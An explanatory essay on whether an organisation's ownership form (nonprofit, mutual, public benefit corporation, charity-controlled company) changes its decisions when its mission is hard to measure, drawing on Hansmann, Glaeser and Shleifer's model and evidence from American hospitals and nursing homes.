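# Whether ownership form changes decisions when an organisation's mission is hard to measure

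## Forms of ownership and what makes a mission hard to measure

An organisation's ownership form is the set of rules, in law and in its charter, that determine who has the right to its profits and to choose the people who control it. Economists and lawyers have argued since the 1970s about whether ownership form changes what an organisation does, especially when its mission is something other than profit and outsiders cannot easily check how well it serves that mission.

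Suppose a company has a new product that its engineers think is probably safe. Another year of testing would remove most of the doubt, but it would cost a year's sales and a competitor might get there first. If the directors answer to shareholders, the people who elect them lose that profit. If the directors run a nonprofit, nobody may take the profit for themselves, so one reason to hurry is weaker. But the nonprofit also has salaries to pay, its engineers want to see their work in use, and it faces the same competitor and safety regulator. Its directors may well release the product on the same day, so comparing the two charters is not enough to tell whether the decisions would differ.

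### Two rights and five forms

The Yale law professor Henry Hansmann supplied much of the vocabulary for discussing ownership. In *Ownership and Organizational Form*, Hansmann (2006) defines owners as people who have both the right to control a firm and the right to its net earnings. He means formal control, which small shareholders in a large listed company have because they elect the board and vote on mergers, even if they never influence its products. The same people usually hold both rights because those who control a firm without a claim on its earnings have little incentive to increase them.

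In a shareholder company, investors receive the profit and elect the directors, both in proportion to the capital they put in. They can also bring a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf, usually against its managers.

A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to the people who control it. Economists call this the non-distribution constraint. Since nobody holds both the right to control a nonprofit and the right to its profits, Hansmann concludes that it has no owner. Its directors generally choose their own successors. In *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, the economist Edward Glaeser (2002) points out that they cannot sell their seats, face no takeover and have no share price to measure themselves against. Directors with that much freedom could use it to test the product for another year. Glaeser argues that as nonprofits grow rich, they increasingly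 follow the wishes of their senior staff, such as doctors in hospitals and professors in universities. He thinks the damage is modest and credits competition with limiting it.

Few people can sue a nonprofit's directors. *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), a Supreme Court of California decision, lists who can sue in that state for breach of a charitable trust: the corporation itself or its members (many nonprofits have none), its officers and directors, people with a legal interest in the assets, the state's Attorney General, and anyone the Attorney General authorises. Ordinary customers and the public are not on the list. Debra Turner, a director of a charitable foundation, had sued four fellow directors over a $15 million settlement with the founder's son. Nobody nominated her at the next board election, and two lower courts held that she had therefore lost the right to continue the suit. The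 Supreme Court reversed, partly because directors could otherwise end any such suit by voting the plaintiff off the board. As for the Attorney General, the legal scholar Brody observes in the *Indiana Law Journal* that few states have the money or inclination to pursue charities aggressively.

Customers own a mutual. In a mutual savings bank the depositors are the members. According to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2014), a US bank regulator, they elect the directors, can remove them for cause, and share what remains if the bank closes. While the bank stays open, they benefit from its profit mainly through better rates or more capital to absorb losses. The OCC adds that members usually sign their votes over to the board by proxy, so the directors of a mutual can be nearly as free as those of a nonprofit. Whether a member may sue on the mutual's behalf depends on the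 law under which the mutual is chartered.

A public benefit corporation (PBC), the form that the AI developer Anthropic uses, is a for-profit company whose stockholders receive the profit and elect the directors. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors, unlike those of an ordinary company, must balance the stockholders' financial interests against a public benefit named in the charter and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The board sets its own objectives and standards for measuring them, and must report on them to stockholders, but not to the public, at least every two years. A director satisfies the duty to balance these interests with any informed and disinterested decision that some person of sound judgment could approve. The statute thus gives directors more discretion, and they could lawfully delay the product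 for a year or release it tomorrow. Only stockholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if that is less and the company is listed, can sue over the balance, so the people at risk from the product have no means of enforcing it.

The last form is a company controlled by a charity. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Ørberg, 2026) defines it as a for-profit business over which a nonprofit has decisive influence, typically through a majority of votes or the power to appoint the board. The charity receives dividends as a shareholder, as do any outside investors. In the United States, outside shareholders can sue over the company's affairs, but only the few people charity law allows can sue over the charity's.

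Eldar and Ørberg distinguish two reasons for a charity to control a company. Some charities want the income, like the foundations behind Rolex and the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. Eldar and Ørberg argue that such companies pursue profit much as their competitors do. Other charities hold control so that the business itself will serve a purpose, as OpenAI's nonprofit was meant to do before 2025. Only the second kind of charity should be expected to hold back a profitable product. The clothing company Patagonia does some of both. It also separates Hansmann's two rights, with a nonprofit receiving the profits to spend on environmental causes and a trust holding the votes.

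### Why the mission is hard to measure

Ownership form would matter much less if everyone could see whether the product was safe. Buyers would refuse a dangerous product or sue, so directors under any form of ownership would have the same reason to test it. The argument about ownership concerns cases where that check fails, which can happen in four different ways.

Sometimes buyers cannot judge quality. When firms first sold commercial fertiliser and hybrid seed to American farmers early in the twentieth century, farmers had little way to tell what was in the bag, and Hansmann describes how investor-owned producers took advantage. Farmers responded by setting up supply cooperatives that they owned themselves. Investor-owned firms won the business back only once quality became visible, partly because of federal disclosure rules. In other cases, buyers may see the quality but be unable to prove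 it. *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) gives the example of a school that hires inferior teachers after the parents have paid. Quality that matters to someone but that no court could check is called non-verifiable.

Some services whose quality is hard to judge are still provided mostly by for-profit firms. Most American dental practices, for example, are for-profit, although patients can't easily assess the work. Hwang and Lund raise this objection to Hansmann in *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025).

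In other cases the result arrives years after the payment. With whole-life insurance, the policyholder pays premiums for decades and the insurer pays out at death. An insurer with shareholders can gamble with the reserves or pay them out as dividends, and if the money later runs short, the policyholders bear most of the loss. According to Hansmann, only mutuals managed to sell such policies in the United States until states began to regulate insurers' reserves in the mid-nineteenth century.

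The harm may also fall on people outside the sale. Someone who buys a jacket can inspect it, but may never hear about pollution in the river below the dye works, which harms other people. Customer ownership, which worked for fertiliser and life insurance, doesn't help here because customers gain from cheap dyeing as much as shareholders would. This is why the trust that votes Patagonia's shares has an environmental purpose and does not simply represent the company's customers.

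Finally, the failure may be so rare that a clean record is poor evidence of safety. Suppose a chemical works has a 1% chance of disaster each year, independent of other years. Its chance of ten clean years in a row is about 90%. A works ten times safer, with a yearly chance of 0.1%, has about a 99% chance of the same record. An inspector who first thought a works equally likely to be either kind should, after ten clean years, put the probability that it is the safer kind at only about 52%. Ruling out the 1% figure at the usual 5% significance level would take roughly 300 clean years at a single site.

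Comparing disaster rates can help distinguish careful organisations from careless ones if there are enough of them. For example, a hundred careless factories would average ten disasters in a decade, while a hundred careful ones would average one. Researchers can compare savings banks this way, although banks tend to fail together, so their failures are not independent. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, which is too few for this kind of comparison.

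### What a comparison can show

Even if nonprofits test their products for longer on average, their legal form may not be the reason. As Philipson and Lakdawalla (2001) write in *Medical Care Output and Productivity in the Nonprofit Sector*, "Firms choose this status; it is not forced upon them." This selection problem affects every study of ownership. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, founders differ in how much they dislike delivering shoddy work, whether from conscience or fear for their reputation. The constraint on taking profits raises quality for any given founder but, under fairly mild conditions, the founders who care most about quality are also the ones who accept the constraint. A simple comparison of nonprofits with for-profits combines these two effects, and so overstates the effect of the legal constraint.

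Customers also choose between forms of ownership, which can bias the comparison in the opposite direction. If families with the frailest relatives prefer nonprofit nursing homes, those homes may record more deaths even if their care is better.

A daughter choosing a home for her father has no reason to care whether the constraint or the founder's character made it good, but this question of selection matters to a legislator considering whether to require the nonprofit form, because a law can impose the constraint but cannot provide the founder. The legislator also cannot infer much from nonprofits' dominance of an industry, because, as Hansmann notes, a nonprofit can survive indefinitely while earning nothing on its capital, and its managers gain no money from selling it to someone who would run it better.

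The other problem is that researchers can compare only what somebody recorded. US nursing homes report residents' serious falls themselves, and the government publishes the rates to help families choose a home. *Nursing Homes Failed to Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), by HHS OIG, the inspector general's office of the US health department, found that homes had left out 43% of the falls that put Medicare-enrolled residents in hospital. HHS OIG's slides of January 2026 give the total as 42,236 falls, so about 18,000 were missing. For-profit homes and chains were among the least likely to report falls. *Home Health Agencies Failed to Report Over Half of Falls*, also by HHS OIG, checked home health agencies' reports against Medicare claims and found that 55% of the falls were missing. For-profit agencies again reported less than nonprofit and government ones.

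Differences in how fully homes record falls can hide differences in how many falls occur. If one group of homes has twelve serious falls and records half of them, while another group of the same size has nine and records two thirds, both records show six. A careful statistician using these records would report no difference between the groups, even though the first had three more serious falls.

A finding of no difference may mean that the two forms behave alike, that the study had too few cases to detect a difference, or that the forms differ in something nobody recorded. The possibility of an unrecorded difference is not evidence that one exists, so people who believe that ownership matters should not use it to dismiss every such finding. If repeated studies find no difference, including in outcomes that managers could not easily manipulate, the simplest explanation is that the two forms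 differ little.

Several research designs reduce the selection problem. One is to follow nonprofits or mutuals that become for-profit, comparing each with its earlier self and with organisations that did not convert. The building, the town and much of the staff stay the same. But organisations still choose whether to convert. Glaeser and Shleifer cite work by Hassett and Hubbard, who found that nonprofit hospitals with a high share of revenue going to wages were less likely to convert, so converts differ from the rest even before they convert. Buyouts offer a related test. When an investment fund buys a nursing home that was already for-profit, the legal form stays the same but how hard the owner presses for profit changes.

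Policy shocks are changes in law or government payment that affect every organisation at once, whatever its form, so researchers can see which ones react. Glaeser draws on two lines of such research. He takes a study by Duggan as evidence that nonprofits can seize a clear chance to make money, but Hansmann, Kessler and McClellan found that nonprofits responded more slowly than their for-profit competitors when demand fell.

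The remaining tool is an instrumental variable, which pushes people towards one form of ownership but affects the outcome in no other way. A typical candidate is living closer to a nonprofit home than to a for-profit one, provided that the neighbourhoods do not differ in residents' health. Distance can deal with the sorting of patients but not the sorting of founders, because a patient who enters a nonprofit home only because it is nearby is still affected by both the constraint and the kind of founder who chose it.

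No research design can detect a fall that went unrecorded or a disaster that has not happened yet. Many researchers therefore study decisions as well as results. They look at, for example, which services a hospital offers, how many nurses a nursing home employs, and how much capital a bank keeps in reserve. They can observe these decisions, like the decision to spend a year on extra testing, even when they cannot observe the consequences.

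## Why ownership could matter when quality cannot be written into a contract

The best-known argument that ownership changes decisions begins with a buyer who cannot tell whether he got what he paid for. Suppose a man gives a relief organisation money to feed a family he will never meet on another continent. If the people who run the organisation send half the food and keep the rest of the money, he won't find out, so he can't sue. In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), Hansmann named this problem contract failure. His solution was the non-distribution constraint, which bars the people who control an organisation from taking its profits. The donor still can't check that the food arrived, but the constraint removes the most obvious reason for not sending it.

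The argument is strongest for gifts, because paying customers often have some way to judge the service. Parents who pay for a summer camp, for example, hear about it from their children. In a later reply to a critic in the *Yale Law Journal*, Hansmann stressed that contract failure is much weaker in the services that nonprofits typically sell than in those that donors pay for. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, goes further, arguing that the idea fits only donors and that nonprofits set up to serve customers solve a different problem. The distinction matters because hospitals, nursing homes and insurers get most of their income from sales.

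### A founder who is paid before she delivers

Glaeser and Shleifer turned the argument into a model of the sale of a product whose quality is non-verifiable.

A founder first decides whether her firm will be for-profit or nonprofit. She then sells one unit of her product and collects the price, P. Only afterwards does she choose the quality, q, and deliver. Buyers know how founders behave under each form, so they pay for the quality they expect:

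P = z − m(q* − expected q)

Here q* is the ideal quality, and z is what buyers would pay for a product of that quality. They pay m less for each unit by which they expect quality to fall short of q*, so m measures how much they care about quality.

Producing quality q costs the founder c(q), and each extra unit of quality costs more than the one before. The marginal cost, c′(q), is also what she saves per unit when she lowers quality slightly. For every unit below the ideal, she also suffers a non-monetary loss b, which could be a bad conscience or embarrassment among people she respects.

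A for-profit founder keeps every dollar she saves. She goes on cutting quality until the next dollar saved is no longer worth the discomfort, which happens where

c′(q) = b

The price has no place in this equation because she already has the money.

A nonprofit founder cannot take the savings home. She can spend them on a better office, long holidays or free meals, which economists call perquisites. A dollar of perquisites is worth only d dollars to her, with d below 1, since she could have bought the same things with cash if she had wanted them. The discomfort of delivering shoddy work is as great as before, so she stops cutting earlier, where

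d·c′(q) = b

Dividing by d gives c′(q) = b/d, which is more than b. Because c′ rises with quality, the nonprofit's quality is higher.

For example, let c(q) = q²/2, so that c′(q) = q, and let b = 1, d = 0.5 and q* = 3. The same founder delivers quality 1 if her firm is for-profit and quality 2 if it is a nonprofit. To deliver quality 2 in a for-profit firm, she would need a conscience twice as strong (b = 2). The constraint only magnifies her existing conscience, so if b were zero, she would cut quality to zero under either form.

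A selfish founder might still accept the constraint because buyers will pay more if she does. Suppose m = 3.5. The table compares her choices when z is 10 and when it is 20.

| | For-profit, z = 10 | Nonprofit, z = 10 | For-profit, z = 20 | Nonprofit, z = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality delivered | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Price | 3 | 6.5 | 13 | 16.5 |
| Production cost | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Cash profit | 2.5 | 4.5 | 12.5 | 14.5 |
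| What that profit is worth to her | 2.5 | 2.25 | 12.5 | 7.25 |
| Discomfort at falling short | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| What she is left with | 0.5 | 1.25 | 10.5 | 6.25 |

The nonprofit earns 2 more in cash in both cases, since buyers pay 3.5 more for a product that costs only 1.5 more to make. The founder also feels 1 less discomfort, so committing herself to higher quality is worth 3 to her. In exchange she loses half the value of the nonprofit's profit, which is 2.25 when z is 10 but 7.25 when z is 20. In general, writing n for nonprofit and f for for-profit, she chooses the nonprofit form if

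(b + m)(q_n − q_f) − [c(q_n) − c(q_f)] > (1 − d) × the nonprofit's cash profit

With the numbers above, this requires m to be more than 3 when z is 10 and more than about 6.3 when z is 20. (The printed wording of Glaeser and Shleifer's Proposition 2 reverses the direction, but their inequality, proof and discussion all match the direction given here.) There is also an upper limit. If z is 10 and m is above 6, buyers expect to be disappointed and pay so little that even the nonprofit isn't worth starting.

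Large expected profits therefore discourage founders from choosing the nonprofit form, even where buyers care a good deal about quality. A founder who chose it expecting z to be 10 could also regret her choice if z turned out to be 20, because she would have 6.25 when she could have had 10.5. The constraint would still keep quality at 2, but she would have a strong reason to look for a way out of it.

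Costs affect the choice of legal form in the same way as prices. An efficient producer expects more profit and so gives up more by becoming a nonprofit, so Glaeser and Shleifer expect the nonprofits in a mixed industry to be the high-cost producers. This sorting could make nonprofits look less efficient in a study even if nonprofit status did not itself raise costs.

So far a dollar of perquisites has been worth the same to the founder however many she has, but realistically each extra dollar is worth less to her than the last. A gift that gives a nonprofit founder more perquisites therefore lowers the value of the next dollar she could save by cutting quality. If d falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the quality in the example rises from 2 to 2.5. The same gift to a for-profit founder has almost no effect on quality, because she always has a use for another dollar of income. Glaeser and Shleifer use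 this to explain why donors prefer nonprofits even without a tax deduction, and why some well-endowed universities make rules that keep themselves short of cash. They also point out other ways of lowering d, such as filling the board with donors or having a religious order run the school.

### Managers and staff

Every saving the founder makes in this model does harm, but in real organisations some savings are harmless, and a good manager looks for them. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) includes both kinds of saving in a model of whether a government should run a service itself or hire a private company. Prisons are its main example. A contract can specify the number of beds, but not how a guard should handle every fight. A private contractor who hires cheaper, less experienced guards keeps the whole saving, so he has too strong an incentive to do this. A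 public manager would keep little of the saving, so he doesn't replace the guards, but he also has little reason to find a better way of running the prison. *Quality, reputation and the choice of organizational form* (Vlassopoulos, 2009) summarises the result: private provision is generally cheaper but may be worse.

A nonprofit's soft incentives have the same drawback. If a new method would make the product both cheaper and safer, the owner with the strongest profit motive may well adopt it first. Soft incentives are worth having where the harm from hidden cuts is large compared with the value of new ideas about cost and quality.

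Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) applies similar reasoning to how organisations pay their employees. A teacher paid according to test scores will spend more time on the test and less on whatever it leaves out. An employer who wants both kinds of teaching but can measure only one may do better to pay a flat salary. A shareholder company can also pay flat salaries, but its owners gain from the measured results, so they have more reason to return to paying for them.

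Some evidence comes from hospitals. *Why Private Firms, Governmental Agencies, and Nonprofit Organizations Behave Both Alike and Differently* finds that three features of the chief executive's job (total pay, the split between salary and bonus, and the job's complexity) account for about half of the difference in the mix of services between ownership forms. That fits the idea that ownership works partly through pay, but it is a correlation, and hospitals that want to provide different services may also choose to pay their executives differently. The finding also suggests that a shareholder company willing to adopt a nonprofit's pay scheme might get part of the effect without changing its owners.

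Staff may also care about the mission. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak model employers and workers who each have a view of what their organisation is for. A nurse who shares her hospital's aims works hard without a large bonus, so both sides gain from a good match. In *Thanks for Nothing?* (2010), Ghatak and Mueller point out that this gain comes from the match, not the legal form. A for-profit company with a mission that people believe in can attract the same nurse. The legal form might still matter to her if she accepts lower pay and wants to know who could change the mission after she joins.

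Ghatak and Mueller's own model is less flattering to nonprofits. A manager and a research assistant both want a project to succeed, and the manager can rescue it if the assistant slacks. Say success is worth 10 to the manager in money and 2 in satisfaction, and he will rescue the project only if success is worth more than 8 to him. In a for-profit firm it is worth 12, so he would step in. The assistant knows this, so the manager has to pay her more to make her work. If he runs a nonprofit and can enjoy only half the money, success is worth 7 to him and he would let the project fail. Because the assistant wants it to succeed, she does the work for a lower wage.

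In this model, the nonprofit form only moves money from the worker to the manager, without raising quality. It also depends on a surplus of motivated workers. Where they are scarce, for-profit firms outbid nonprofits for them. Ghatak and Mueller left hidden quality out of the model to isolate this effect, and they accept that including it would make nonprofits look better. But their result means that low pay and devoted staff are poor evidence that a nonprofit is serving the public well.

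### Reputation as a substitute

In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the founder sells only once. Most real sellers want to sell again, and a seller caught delivering shoddy work will get a lower price next time. Vlassopoulos extends the model to repeat sales, in which buyers pay for high quality until the founder cheats them once. After that, they never pay for more than the quality they would expect in a single sale.

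If a founder cares enough about future sales, she keeps her promise under these terms and prefers the for-profit form at every level of m. Her reputation already gets her the high price, so accepting the constraint would only cost her part of the profit.

In the example with z = 10 and m = 3.5, Vlassopoulos's formulas imply that the for-profit founder would promise quality 4.5. (The price formula continues to reward quality above the benchmark q*.) She would keep that promise if a dollar in the next period is worth at least 53 cents to her today. For a nonprofit founder, the threshold is 50 cents. Below 50 cents, neither can sustain a reputation and the original model applies again. The nonprofit can therefore keep a promise that the for-profit can't only in the narrow range between 50 and 53 cents.

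How demanding this is depends on the length of a period, which is the time buyers need to learn what they got and react. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a dollar due in about thirteen years is worth 53 cents today. Restaurant customers find out the same evening. Parents learn about a nursery within months, and even those whose children have left can warn others. A family may wait forty years to learn whether a life insurer will pay. Where the failure is a rare disaster, as at the chemical works, a reputation for safety is hard to gain or lose.

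Reputation therefore answers the contract-failure theory well for services that people buy often and can judge afterwards, but poorly for the hardest cases described in the previous section. Vlassopoulos says he wants to limit the theory, not dismiss it, and he leaves room for it where donations are a large part of revenue. Glaeser and Shleifer had already conceded that reputation, competition and certification often suffice. They explain the absence of nonprofit doctors' practices by noting that patients can easily switch doctors or get a second opinion, and that nobody donates to such practices. The same explanation applies to the for-profit dentists whom Hwang and Lund cited against Hansmann.

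In Vlassopoulos's model, buyers can always tell whether the founder cheated. Albert Choi's *Relational Sanctions against Non-Profit Organizations* assumes instead that quality is partly luck, so customers can't distinguish cheating from misfortune. They punish bad quality by buying less for a while, which means they sometimes punish an honest firm. The punishment must last long enough to deter cheating, but it can be shorter for a nonprofit, which is less tempted to cheat. With strong enough punishments, both forms deliver the same expected quality. An entirely selfish founder may still choose to be a nonprofit, because she loses less business to undeserved punishment. Choi finds this more likely when profit margins are thin, when for-profit firms pay tax, and when careful work is only loosely related to good results.

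If Choi is right, the constraint could have an effect even if both kinds of hospital provided equal quality, because customers might be getting the same result with a milder threat. But that difference would not matter in practice to a patient choosing between the two hospitals.

### What a nonprofit might want instead

An organisation without a profit motive may pursue various other goals. Joseph Newhouse's *Toward a Theory of Nonprofit Institutions* (1970) describes a hospital that only needs to break even and whose managers want it to be large and prestigious. Such a hospital may buy the most advanced equipment in the city when a cheaper clinic would have helped its patients more. In this account, ownership changes decisions, but it improves the kind of quality that doctors and other hospitals admire, which may not be what patients most need.

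This result could come from the influence of senior staff, which Glaeser thinks grows with a nonprofit's wealth. In his model of a nonprofit, the manager, workers, customers and donors each have preferences about what the organisation should do. In a for-profit firm, shareholders can use pay to cancel out the pressure that senior staff put on the manager. A nonprofit has nobody with the same interest in doing so. Boards can easily check salaries and new buildings, so staff press for things that are harder to see, such as more research or a lighter teaching load. Staff gain influence as the founding donors die and lose it when money is short. Around 1890, trustees of American universities could dismiss a professor for his religious views. A century later, professors had far more say in how universities were run. Museum curators gained less power, which he attributes to museums holding their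 wealth as art and still having to ask donors for cash.

Glaeser expects nonprofit boards to be weakest where quality is hidden, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes a board will protect quality that nobody can measure. Hwang and Lund (2025) reply that the nonprofit enterprises they studied had long records of economic success and no runaway waste, even though their directors answered to no shareholders. This is a good answer to the charge of inefficiency, but it doesn't settle whether the enterprises served their stated purposes. Enterprises that wasted their money may also have closed before anyone could study them.

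The effect of a weak board depends largely on what the staff want. Glaeser notes that their preferences are often altruistic. A board that gives in to a laboratory's engineers will test a product for longer if they are the people who worry most about shipping something dangerous, but will ship it early if they mostly want to see their work in use.

Tax is another possible motive for choosing nonprofit status. In the United States, nonprofits pay little tax on their income, and donors to charities can deduct their gifts. Darius Lakdawalla and Tomas Philipson treat nonprofits largely as competitors with a cost advantage, partly from tax and partly because a manager who values output for its own sake will keep producing at a price a profit-seeker would refuse. Glaeser and Shleifer object that the Sierra Club, founded in 1892, predates the modern income tax. They add that 55% of American donors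 in 1994 came from households earning under $40,000, which had little to deduct, and that volunteers, who get no deduction for their time, supply nearly 40% of nonprofits' labour. Yet Glaeser, writing alone a year later, found it hard to imagine a thriving American nonprofit sector without the deduction.

Both may be right, because founders' reasons for choosing the form are separate from its later effects on them. In the model, quality depends on b and d, whatever the reason for the choice. A founder who chose nonprofit status for the tax break still can't take the profits for herself, though she has more reason than a zealot to look for ways around the rule.

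### Whether quality should differ at all

*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, rejects the argument outright. It argues that nonprofit managers also gain from cheating, because poor work takes less effort and costs less, and that any gain is enough to make them cheat, even if it is smaller than a for-profit manager's. It predicts that both kinds of firm will cheat, buyers will lower what they pay, and every seller will end up offering the lowest quality.

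In Glaeser and Shleifer's terms, this is the case where b is zero, so the dispute is about whether managers mind delivering bad work at all. Complete indifference seems an odd assumption for nurses and teachers, and the constraint can magnify even a slightly positive b. The article's point about signals is stronger. People who would have made little profit anyway, including the incompetent, give up the least by becoming a nonprofit. Glaeser and Shleifer's result about high-cost producers implies the same. Buyers who treat the nonprofit form as proof of good character may therefore be wrong.

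Customers may also not notice whether a firm is a nonprofit. Vlassopoulos observes that the theory holds only if they know which kind of firm they are dealing with, because otherwise they won't pay the nonprofit more. The nonprofit founder in the example would still deliver quality 2, since that choice depends only on b and d, but she would have no selfish reason to choose the nonprofit form.

A founder with a strong conscience may not need the nonprofit form. Glaeser and Shleifer remark that Mother Teresa could presumably have run a for-profit firm and still convinced everyone that she cared for the poor. Eldar (2026), in *The Organization of Social Enterprise*, models founders who receive donations to help people whose abilities vary and are hard to judge. Some founders give things away, such as training. Others set up businesses that deal with the people they want to help, for example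 by employing them, and so learn what each can do. When abilities vary enough, all the founders choose to run such businesses, and the quality of the help is then the same whether the businesses are for-profit or nonprofit.

Arguments like these might explain why researchers have had trouble finding the difference that the theory predicts. Dubrovinsky and Winter (2015), in *Organizational form and output quality*, call the lack of support puzzling and suggest that sellers differ in their ability to provide high quality, and buyers in their ability to judge it. Their main prediction is that quality varies more among for-profit firms than among nonprofits, and they report preliminary evidence from American hospitals that supports it. Suppose half the for-profit hospitals in a city deliver quality 1 and half deliver 3, while every nonprofit delivers 2. A study that compared only averages would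 find no difference. But a patient who can judge quality will choose a for-profit hospital that delivers 3, while one who can't might sensibly choose a nonprofit to avoid the risk of getting 1.

Child care offers a more direct test because trained observers can rate the care, even though a parent couldn't prove its quality in court. According to Vlassopoulos's review of American and Canadian research, most studies find higher average ratings at nonprofit centres. He adds that the gap is modest, that some for-profit centres are excellent and some nonprofits poor, and that nonprofits in some places receive larger subsidies, which could explain part of the difference. Some for-profit centres may also offer longer hours and convenient locations instead of better care. The ratings are consistent with the contract-failure theory, but they don't show how much of the gap is due to the constraint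 on distributing profits.

### Five conditions

A conscientious founder may protect quality under any form of ownership. The form itself changes what an organisation does only if five conditions hold.

1. Cutting hidden quality has to pay. The two forms should differ only where a cut would raise profits and neither buyers nor a regulator would punish it.

2. The people in control must have no other way to take the gain. They could raise their own salaries, buy supplies from companies they own, or hold shares in a subsidiary. If such routes let the founder in the example enjoy 90 cents of every dollar she saves, d is 0.9 and her nonprofit delivers quality 1.1, hardly better than the for-profit's 1.

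3. The organisation has to be able to survive without investors who demand control. Glaeser and Shleifer's founder has no such problem because her customers pay before she produces anything. A firm that has to build an expensive plant first needs capital, and a nonprofit can't sell shares in itself. It can use gifts, loans and past surpluses. If those run out, it may have to sell part of a subsidiary to investors, who can ask for seats on the board, or for a change of form, as a condition of paying.

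4. The form has to be hard to undo. Glaeser and Shleifer note that the constraint is worthless as a promise if the founder can collect the high price, convert to a for-profit and keep the money. American law restricts what may happen to a converted nonprofit's assets, though they concede that some abuses occur. The expectation of a conversion can do damage before it happens. A founder who sees an even chance of converting and pocketing the savings values each dollar at 75 cents on average, and she delivers quality 1.3 instead of 2.

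5. Somebody has to be able and willing to enforce the rules. Shareholders who sue are trying to recover their own money. The few people who may sue a charity's directors usually have nothing to gain, and a director who tries it may lose her seat, as Debra Turner did. Some rules are also easier to enforce than others. An auditor can trace a payment to a director's brother. It is much harder for a court to decide that the directors should have spent another year testing a product.

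## American hospitals: similar measured outcomes, different choices of services

American hospitals offer a good test of these arguments because nonprofits, companies and governments all run them. In 1990, California had 209 private nonprofit general hospitals, 104 for-profit ones and 84 public ones (Duggan 2000, *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*).

A hospital can also make money by cutting quality that is hard to see. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, pays hospitals a fixed price for most stays, based mainly on the patient's diagnosis. A hospital that sends a stroke patient home two days early is paid the same and keeps the money it saves. The patient's family may never learn whether the extra days would have helped him.

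### Deaths and recovery

If for-profit hospitals did this more often, their patients should eventually fare worse. In *Hospital ownership and cost and quality of care*, Sloan, Picone and colleagues (2001) studied Medicare patients who had just fallen ill with one of four common conditions. They found no difference by ownership in patients' survival, cognition, ability to manage everyday tasks or living arrangements. However, Medicare paid more over the first six months for patients who had gone to for-profit hospitals.

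The result on payments is less secure than the one on outcomes. In a 1998 draft, Sloan and colleagues found that for-profit and nonprofit hospitals cost about the same and that only government hospitals were cheaper. The draft lists the four conditions as hip fracture, stroke, coronary heart disease and congestive heart failure. Both versions found little or no difference in survival. The survival result is good evidence for the view that ownership doesn't matter, because a hospital can't easily manipulate whether a patient is alive six months later.

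McClellan and Staiger (2000), in *Comparing Hospital Quality at For-Profit and Not-for-Profit Hospitals*, found that elderly patients with heart disease died more often at for-profit hospitals than at not-for-profit ones between 1984 and 1994, and that the gap grew over the decade. But much of the gap came from where the for-profit hospitals were located. Compared with other hospitals in the same market, for-profit hospitals seemed, if anything, slightly better. Death rates also varied enormously among hospitals of each type, so a patient could infer little about his chances at a hospital from who owned it.

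Another way to remove the effect of location is to follow hospitals that change their ownership form. Picone, Chou and Sloan, three of the researchers who had found no difference in outcomes a year earlier, did this in *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?* (2002). They studied 73,503 admissions of elderly patients to 3,645 hospitals between 1984 and 1995. In that period, 133 of the hospitals changed from nonprofit or public to for-profit, and 81 changed the other way.

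At the hospitals that became for-profit, the share of patients who died within a year rose from 25% among those admitted five or more years before the conversion to 39% among those admitted one or two years after it. Picone and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age, illnesses and disabilities and compared each hospital with itself in earlier years. They estimated an increase of 9 percentage points, which disappeared from the third year onwards. When they instead compared hospitals within the same area, the increase was 12 points at first and 5 points later.

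Adjusted death rates were flat up to the year of conversion, which suggests that care was not already getting worse, even though many hospitals convert because they are in financial trouble. Hospitals that gave up for-profit status had no similar increase in deaths, which is evidence against the idea that any change of owner raises deaths by disrupting a hospital's work.

A loss of skilled staff may be the cause. In the year of conversion, the hospitals' spending on wages fell much faster than their number of staff, which suggests that they lost their more skilled employees first. Three or more years after conversion, operating margins were 6 percentage points higher than long before it. Picone and colleagues think that the new managers cut too far, noticed the results and partly reversed the cuts.

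This is the best evidence that the legal form itself can increase deaths, but it rests on few patients. Only about 200 of the admissions were one or two years after a conversion to for-profit status, so a 9-point increase means fewer than twenty additional deaths. The margin of error puts the increase between about 2 and 17 points. In the comparison of the same hospitals before and after conversion, the increases in deaths within 30 days and within six months were too small to distinguish from chance.

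Sloan's *Hospital Ownership Conversions* used different data, a national sample of hospital discharge records, and found that converting to for-profit status had no effect on deaths in hospital, although more patients developed complications from pneumonia. The two results are compatible. Picone and colleagues had expected a profit-seeking hospital to protect patients on the ward, where deaths are easily noticed, and to save money on things like tests and planning for the patient's return home, with any harm from those savings appearing months later. But a chance result in a small sample could produce the same pattern, so the case for a lasting effect on deaths is weak.

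### Poor patients and unprofitable services

Duggan studied decisions instead of outcomes. In 1990, California began paying hospitals extra for treating the poor. The payment depended on the share of a hospital's costs that came from uninsured patients and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Hospitals with a share below 25% got no extra payment. Those above it received $240 to $1,052 for each day a Medicaid patient spent there, with higher rates for higher shares. An average hospital just below the threshold could gain about $3 million the next year by attracting a few more poor patients.

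If nonprofits cared less about money than for-profits, they should have responded less. Duggan compared hospitals that had qualified for the programme or were close to qualifying with hospitals of the same ownership that were further away. In the first group, for-profits admitted about 540 additional Medicaid patients a year and nonprofits about 700. The average hospital admitted just under 2,000. The difference between for-profits and nonprofits could easily be chance, but the nonprofits' response is unlikely to have been smaller by more than about 110 patients. Public hospitals hardly responded, because local governments cut their subsidies by about $104 for every $100 the hospitals received from the programme.

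Hospitals received no daily payment for uninsured patients. Between 1990 and 1995, nonprofit hospitals' share of the state's uninsured patients fell from 48% to 42% and for-profit hospitals' share fell from 15% to 11%, with public hospitals treating the rest.

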